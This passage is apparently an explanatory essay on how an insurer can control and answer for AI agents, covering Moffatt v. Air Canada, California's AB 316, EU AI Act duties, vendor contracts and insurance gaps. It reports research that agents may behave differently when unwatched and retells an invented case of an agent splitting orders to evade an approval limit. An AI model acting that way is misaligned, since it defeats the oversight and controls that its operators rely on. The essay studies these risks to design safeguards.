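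Dismissal also removes a bad worker, and an organisation can do the same with agents by replacing a faulty configuration. This can protect the insurer better than dismissing one clerk, because it corrects every instance at once. Developers can also penalise bad behaviour during training, though a deployer that rents its model usually can't.

Monitoring may not be an adequate substitute for dismissal as a deterrent. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research suggesting that agents can appear to follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently otherwise. An insurer that relied on monitoring to deter its agents would therefore have well-behaved agents only where it was already watching. It is safer to assume that nothing deters the agent and to rely on limits that work without deterrence.

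Sanctions can still influence the people around the agent. The insurer can hold an owner responsible for skipping a test, or make a vendor pay for an unannounced change. But punishing owners for every error would give them a reason to hide errors, and learning about errors is more important to the insurer than assigning blame.

### What the law already settles

An employee who harms a customer can sometimes be sued personally. An agent has no money and no legal personality, so a customer it harms has to seek redress from an organisation. The Canadian case usually cited for this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

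After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told him he could book a flight at once and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Under the policy on the airline's bereavement travel page, which the chatbot linked to, customers could not apply after travelling. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. A tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

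Air Canada didn't lose simply because its chatbot was wrong. The tribunal found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, had failed to take reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy, and had caused a loss because he reasonably relied on the answer. It awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. (The two fares listed in the decision add up to 1,640.36 dollars, but the tribunal used 1,630.36, so Moffatt apparently received ten dollars too little.)

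The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it leaves an important defence untested because Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them. Another company might do better with a clear term that the customer had seen. Even so, a deployer would be unwise to expect a court to treat its agent as a separate party.

California has ruled out a similar argument by statute. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) explains that legislators were concerned because liability often depends on whether a defendant could have foreseen the harm, and autonomous systems can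 behave in ways that nobody foresaw.

The statute is narrower than that worry suggests, because a defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another party was partly at fault. If a Californian customer sued the insurer over a rejected claim, the insurer couldn't argue that the agent decided by itself, but it could argue that the vendor had changed the model without notice. It would need logs detailed enough to trace the error to that change.

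### European rules in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers, who develop AI systems, and on deployers, who use them under their own authority. An insurer that builds its own agents on a rented model may be both. The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems and haven't started yet. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

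From then on, deployers of high-risk systems will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. The stand-alone category includes AI used in employment, education and credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). In insurance, it covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so home-contents claims are probably outside it.

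Although some other duties were postponed, Stephenson Harwood's *The "Digital Omnibus" on AI* (2026) warns that the core transparency duties still began on 2 August 2026. These include making sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, which matters for an agent that writes to claimants.

The insurer could also take on new duties by changing what an agent is for. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a company becomes a system's provider if it changes the intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. If the insurer bought a general document-reading agent and used it to rank job applicants, it would have the provider's duties for that use. The original provider would then have to supply documentation, known limitations and some technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system to a high-risk use.

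The AI Act does not give people harmed by an agent a right to sue, so they have to rely on other laws. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, 2026) lists the revised Product Liability Directive among the laws that providers of agents must meet alongside the Act. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and the older rules still apply to products that reach it before then.

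The new directive treats software as a product. An injured person must show that it was defective and caused the damage, but needn't show that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer of a defective component can be liable too, which could include a model vendor. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help a customer whose claim the insurer wrongly rejected. It could cover the damage if the insurer gave customers an agent meant to shut off the water when it detects a leak, and the agent opened the valve instead and flooded the kitchen.

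### Contracts with vendors

Once the insurer has compensated a customer, it may try to recover the money from its vendor. Whether it can depends mainly on the contract. Large model vendors have usually given business customers an indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses, for copyright claims over a model's output, while limiting most other liability to about a year's fees. Neither term helps much with a misread date. If the insurer pays the vendor 40,000 dollars a year and a faulty update costs it 270,000, a limit of one year's fees would leave the insurer with at least 230,000 of the loss.

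IMDA advises organisations to settle security, performance guarantees and data protection in the contract, and to reconsider the deployment if gaps remain. A small insurer has little power to raise a large vendor's liability limit. It may have more success with terms that prevent losses, such as 30 days' notice of model changes, continued access to the old version, and logs of every tool call. These terms would probably be worth more to the insurer than a slightly higher limit, because they let it find a fault before paying 200 claims a day.

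### What insurance may leave out

The insurer can buy insurance against its own mistakes, but ordinary policies may not cover them. Policies that cover theft by employees often define an employee as a natural person, so they might not cover an agent that sends money to a fraudster. Some policies now exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

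Insurers have reason to be careful when many of their customers use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing 100,000 dollars in a year through its agents. If the failures are independent, about ten companies claim each year, and the total rarely exceeds 2 million dollars. If all 1,000 use one model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and 100 million dollars in the other. The average is a million dollars a year in both cases, but only a very large insurer could survive paying 100 million at once.

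A deployer that can show separate loss limits, tested backups and a way to run without the model should be a better risk to insure. It may still have to bear the first part of any loss. A policy that pays only the part of each loss above 50,000 dollars would not cover the 100,000 dollars a year that the insurer loses in small overpayments, because no single overpayment comes near 50,000 dollars.

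### When a customer or supplier brings an agent

So far the insurer has known which agents were in its system. Reid and colleagues warn that organisations may wrongly assume they know this whenever they expect to be dealing with a human. If a claimant uses an AI browser to fill in the form, the insurer's agents are dealing with an agent that the insurer never configured. This can happen without any change to the insurer's software.

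The insurer can't inspect, instruct or stop that agent, or even be sure it exists. A person whose claim is rejected might give up or phone, but an agent could submit 40 slightly reworded versions until one succeeds. The insurer still controls its own form, so it can ask whether software filled it in, limit repeated submissions and compare each new version with the earlier ones.

The insurer still has a duty to assess the claim properly when a machine submits it. The customer may have responsibilities as well. California's statute covers anyone who "used" AI, so if the insurer sued a customer there over a false claim, she couldn't defend herself by saying that her browser had autonomously added a made-up television to the claim.

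Vendors can add agents to software the company already owns. The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, restricts such agents by default to the vendor's own product. For example, an agent in a scheduling tool can rearrange meetings there but can't act across MSD's other systems. MSD gives up some useful automation but avoids unexpected interactions between different vendors' agents.

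### When the vendor changes the model

After a model update, the insurer is still the only organisation directing the system, but its earlier test results may no longer apply. If the vendor makes the switch on its own, the insurer also loses control over the timing.

None of the insurer's liability to customers moves to the vendor as a result. Under *Moffatt*, a customer would need to show that the insurer had failed to take reasonable care, and its use of an untested model on live claims would help her case. European law adds uncertainty because, according to Nannini, the boundary is unclear between adaptive behaviour that a provider anticipated and a "substantial modification", which can bring new duties under the AI Act.

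The best protection is to fix the version by contract and rerun perhaps 1,000 old claims before accepting a new one. If the vendor won't allow this, the insurer can at least lower the daily loss limit from 90,000 to 65,000 dollars for the first week after each change.

### When departments want different things

Control can also fail when no outsider is involved. Gilbert + Tobin retells an invented example from Reid and colleagues' 2025 study, in which one agent tries to keep products in stock and another tries to keep cash in the bank. The stock agent orders more, and the cash agent delays the orders. The stock agent marks everything as critical, so the cash agent requires the finance chief to approve any order above 10,000 dollars. The stock agent then splits its orders into purchases of 9,999 dollars.

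Each department could defend its own agent's objective, but the company no longer has anyone who can change both objectives unless a manager above the two departments steps in. A combined limit on orders from one supplier would stop the splitting, but someone would still have to decide how much stock the company should hold. Only a person with authority over both departments can do that, which is another reason for the system to have its own owner.

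To outsiders, the departments are still one company, which keeps the whole liability. IMDA gives the example of a support agent that offers refunds while a revenue agent blocks them. A customer who relied on the offer would have an argument much like Moffatt's against Air Canada. The airline's chatbot contradicted the correct information on its web page, and the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known which to believe.

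### When an action binds an outsider

Suppose the insurer lets its payment agent replace damaged televisions by ordering them from a shop, and the agent orders 30 by mistake. Rolling back the agent doesn't cancel the order, and the shop may already have loaded the van. The insurer can no longer undo the order on its own, because it needs the shop's consent or a right to cancel.

The organisation will probably have to pay for the televisions or compensate the shop, even though the order was a mistake. It might be able to escape the contract if the shop should have noticed that something was wrong. An order for 3,000 televisions would look odd to most shops, but an order for 30 might not after a storm.

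The insurer can agree with the shop beforehand that no order is binding until a person confirms it, or that the insurer may cancel an order within two hours. A limit of five televisions per order would also help, as long as the agent can't get around it by placing several orders.
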